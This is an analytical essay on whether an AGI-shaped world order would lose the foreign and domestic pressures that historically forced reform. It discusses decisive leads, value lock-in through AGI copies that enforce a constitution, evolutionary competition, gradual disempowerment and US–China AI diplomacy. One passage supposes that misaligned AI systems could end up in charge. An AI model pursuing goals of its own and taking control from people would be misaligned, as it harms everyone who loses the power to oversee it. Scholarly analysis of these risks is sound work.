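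Distance from the enemy explains even less about the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans. Hawaii was closer to Japan than California, and Japan had bombed it. People of Japanese descent made up more than a third of its population. The army put the territory under martial law but interned fewer than 2,000 of them, because the islands' economy could not run without their labour. On the West Coast, where they were a small minority and white farmers wanted their land, the army removed nearly all of them.

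## Forecasts: whether a world order shaped by AI would lose this pressure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove the protection that people of Japanese descent had in Hawaii, because a government could replace the workers it locked up. AGI could also make one country so strong that no other could threaten it. Forecasts of these changes rest on reasoning and analogy, since nobody has yet seen a state that can do without its people.

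### One country far ahead

If AI systems can do the research that improves AI, progress could speed up sharply. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that even a small lead could then become a decisive advantage, because capability would grow faster than exponentially.

An example with invented figures shows why the kind of growth matters. If a country's AI capability doubles every year and its rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. Suppose instead that the leader's next doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, with the rival still six months behind. The leader starts 1.5 times as capable, but is 17 times as capable after five doublings and more than 500 times after ten. Shortages of chips or energy would slow this growth at some point, and the final gap depends on when.

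Economic history offers a milder version. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. If "similar" means the same gain relative to everybody else, the figure should be about 75%. That share might still be enough for conquest. But several countries could accelerate at almost the same time, and a poor country can hold out against a rich one. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery that can reach Seoul.

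Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm the other powers without bloodshed. Other countries could try to stop it by threatening war or withholding components that chip factories need. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative.

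A globally dominant country would lose what MacAskill calls "one historically important source of pressure to change", whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship. Weaker countries might still gain from a democratic hegemon, since Boix found that democracy spread most easily when democracies dominated. But no foreign power could make the hegemon correct its wrongs. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be even worse placed to correct them, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument, and people who seize that much power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

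### How AI could hold values fixed

Regimes that hoped to last forever have so far failed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2022) discusses four causes: foreign states intervene, leaders grow old and die, new technology favours new values, and soldiers or subjects rebel. Foreign states can also influence a regime without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation and rearmed after Perry's visit, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

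A world government would have no foreign states to worry about, AI systems would not age, and automated police would not mutiny. Ageing may have done little to shorten dictators' rule, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

A government that wanted to make its constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and then require every military and police system to obey that AGI. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local accident could destroy them all. Working copies would have to keep learning, which might shift their goals, so the government could restart an original copy from time to time and check the others against it. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they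 meant by the American constitution, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote among copies with slightly different experience. If each copy has a 5% chance of judging wrongly, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time and a majority of five about 0.1%. A flaw shared by all the copies is the harder problem, because voting does not correct it. Still, they conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

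It would not need that stability at the start. Leaders who can count on ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 10% risk of losing power in the first period and halve it in each later one, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% a period, they have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, but those ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years because each is twice as long as the last.

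Rulers might also choose the values of the people they govern. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences somebody will design, and thinks parents may be able to choose the preferences of their biological children. A dictator would not need to suppress a population designed to approve of the regime. This is a serious problem for Buchanan's account of moral progress, in which people who resist domination keep up the pressure for reform without help from abroad.

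All these forecasts assume that people learn to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. Finnveden and colleagues think this is likely with enough time, partly because a dominant power could accept slow and inefficient methods. If people deploy AGI widely without learning to do this, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge, so failure would probably not restore ordinary politics. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, and do not estimate how likely anyone is to attempt it.

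A world with several great powers could become static too. If defending territory became permanently much easier than attacking it, each power could keep what it had indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks advanced technology, or the distances between stars, might give them a permanent one. Neither defeat nor the threat of invasion would then push rulers to reform. Weaker forms of pressure would survive, because rivals could still set an example or compete for the good opinion of others.

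### Competition that nobody controls

Assadi worries about the opposite outcome, an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical model is the spread of farming. In the future, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might compete for work until they had lost every trait that did not make them better at it. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they would stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them earn a living.

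Assadi can see only three ways to prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so strong that each society can ignore the others. Estimating the probability of each gives a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of no world government is 0.6, the chance of no strong coordination in that case is also 0.6, and the chance of no strong defences if both are missing is 0.7. Multiplying them gives 0.252, or about one in four. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation leaves out extinction and assumes that an evolutionary future always follows when all three are absent.

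A world government would end foreign pressure for reform, and strong defences would remove most of its force. Strong coordination would preserve more of it, because states could agree to ban one harmful practice and go on competing in everything else, as they did when they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But agreements need enforcement. Assadi discusses robots that two rivals would build together to enforce a treaty, and admits that either side might sabotage them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a flaw in software for checking that a country was dismantling real warheads. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material.

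Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. The history of reform suggests that the answer depends on whether competitors need people who cooperate willingly, need people they hold captive, or don't need people.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

In the worked example from the theory of reform, the elite freed its workers because free people defended the state better. Suppose instead that machines supply the army, and the regime survives a rival with probability 0.9 under either system. The elite's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 from bondage and 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378 from freedom, so it keeps bondage. Rivalry is as dangerous as before but no longer favours emancipation. Machines would not have to do all the fighting to have this effect, because the elite prefers bondage once the regime's chance of surviving without willing soldiers rises above 0.378/0.50,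 or about 76%.

If machines also did nearly all the work, forced labour would be worth almost nothing, and the elite would have no more reason to hold people in bondage than to free them. The danger would then be that states neglect their people. Suppose two rival states each produce 10 with machines, and one spends 2 on a decent life for its people. It has 8 left for its army, while its rival has 10. If the chance of winning a war is proportional to military spending, the generous state wins 44% of the time instead of 50%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how rivalry could put a state that treats its people well at a disadvantage once those people add nothing to its strength.

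*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this argument about states, economies and cultures in general. It follows the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they depended on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Even a dictator needs human police and officials, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. AI could supply the revenue and the force instead, and surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and carry out the laws, and the state would lose less by taking away civil liberties.

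In this account, rivalry helps to cause the loss. A state that kept human soldiers and officials to preserve its people's bargaining power would fall behind states that did not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that an army without AI would be outmatched, so governments would hand over control in small steps that each seemed sensible. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

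The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or minerals and so has less need to tax or educate its people. Some writers therefore call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many such countries. *Position* (2026), a paper that recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

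Oman had a large resource income and still cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, with roughly the same resource income per head, cut infant mortality only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether the rulers faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Norway did well for a different reason, since it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

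Resource income therefore does not determine how a state treats its people. But AI could weaken the protections in both countries. Oman's rulers feared rebels whom automated police might have stopped, and Norway needed its people to run the country and the oil industry, work that AI might do instead. Norway is still the more encouraging case because it suggests that institutions built before the oil income arrives can control how the government spends it.

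*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that people would keep control through politics because they will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good reason to doubt that people in established democracies would lose control quickly. It is less reassuring over decades because the vote can be taken away, as southern American states took it from most Black men once the federal government no longer needed Black soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If some important work still needs people, those who do it will keep some bargaining power, though other people might not.

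Some past reforms did not come from a ruler's need for people. Antoninus Pius gave Roman slaves a way to complain about cruel masters, and British voters paid for patrols against other countries' slave traders. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk (unlikely but very damaging) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. The forecast of disempowerment is strongest for countries whose rulers already answer only to the people they need.

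### Substitutes for foreign pressure

If foreign pressure disappeared, something inside a society would have to drive reform instead. MacAskill proposes open debate, which requires people to defend their moral views against objections. Debate worked without pressure from rivals in Britain, where voters kept the anti-slavery patrols going. But those voters could punish a government at the next election, and debate is much weaker where listeners have no such power.

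Competition could also continue inside a single state. Assadi distinguishes uncontrolled competition from the kind that people set up for a purpose, such as elections and markets, which could exist under a world government. Regions with their own laws could compete for residents. History gives only modest support for the idea that this leads to reform. Millions of Black Americans left the South for other states in the twentieth century, but the southern states kept segregation until federal courts and Congress acted. The domains of Tokugawa Japan had their own laws, and none ended outcaste status. Competition for residents also works best when a region wants more workers, and AGI would remove that motive.

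Another substitute is to require renegotiation in the rules themselves. *AGI and World Government* proposes that any AGI project that might become a world government should start under temporary terms, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a fixed number of years. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began in 1964 under interim agreements that its members later replaced. When the terms are renegotiated, the designers would know more and could consult advanced AI about the permanent arrangement.

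The note also proposes that governments lead the project rather than a company, because a company's AI would probably answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. It recommends that several governments share control, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each would have a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by size. One vote per citizen would let a country take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, and one vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States.

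More controversially, Forethought would admit only democracies. It argues that extending control from one person to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Outsiders would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, partly to give them less reason to attack.

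The history of reform suggests that the number of people represented matters less than whose interests differ from those of the rulers. Serfs, colonial subjects and women had no vote in the governments that ruled them, and the members of a coalition of rich democracies could all overlook the same wrong. The note accepts that neither version would represent most beings with moral status, because most are not yet born, and animals and digital minds would have no say either. Renegotiation among the same members would not give any of these groups a say.

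The members would also have little reason to reopen terms that suited them. AI might help, because if it could fix a constitution permanently, it could also enforce a date for reviewing it. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist every change except those from sources its founders approved, such as voting or moral reflection. A review clause could force a review, but it could not make the reviewers care about people who were absent.

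### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and people have used their rivalry to argue both for and against restrictions on AI. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that if this is true, racing is dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The builders might lose control of a system that could defeat a superpower, and anyone who did control it could probably overpower democratic checks at home.

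Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides should prefer joint restraint if each trusts the other. Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 3 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so inspections that raise this confidence can prevent a race. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a state that won the race alone would be safe.

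The American government has mostly used its rivalry with China as a reason to regulate AI less. Its national AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treated regulation as an obstacle. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing.

More came of their next meeting, on 20 September 2026, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Korea Times reported Bessent's account (*Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026), and China Daily described the exchanges as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After the summit that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for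 reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, Bessent said the United States and China would compete while exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump did say that he and Xi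 had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details.

In these talks, rivalry has produced cooperation on dangers that both governments share, much as the superpowers set up a hotline in the Cold War. None of the announced measures covers how either government may use AI on its own people, for example in surveillance or policing. Neither government can easily raise the subject without inviting questions about its own conduct, and neither has a strong military reason to.

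The United States and China are also competing for the support of other countries, which is necessary if reputation is to drive reform. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which others can download and adapt. Governments that receive capable AI at little cost may care more about the technology than about how China treats its citizens. In the Cold War, the United States wanted Africans and Asians to admire its society, but a country that supplies software only needs them to use it.
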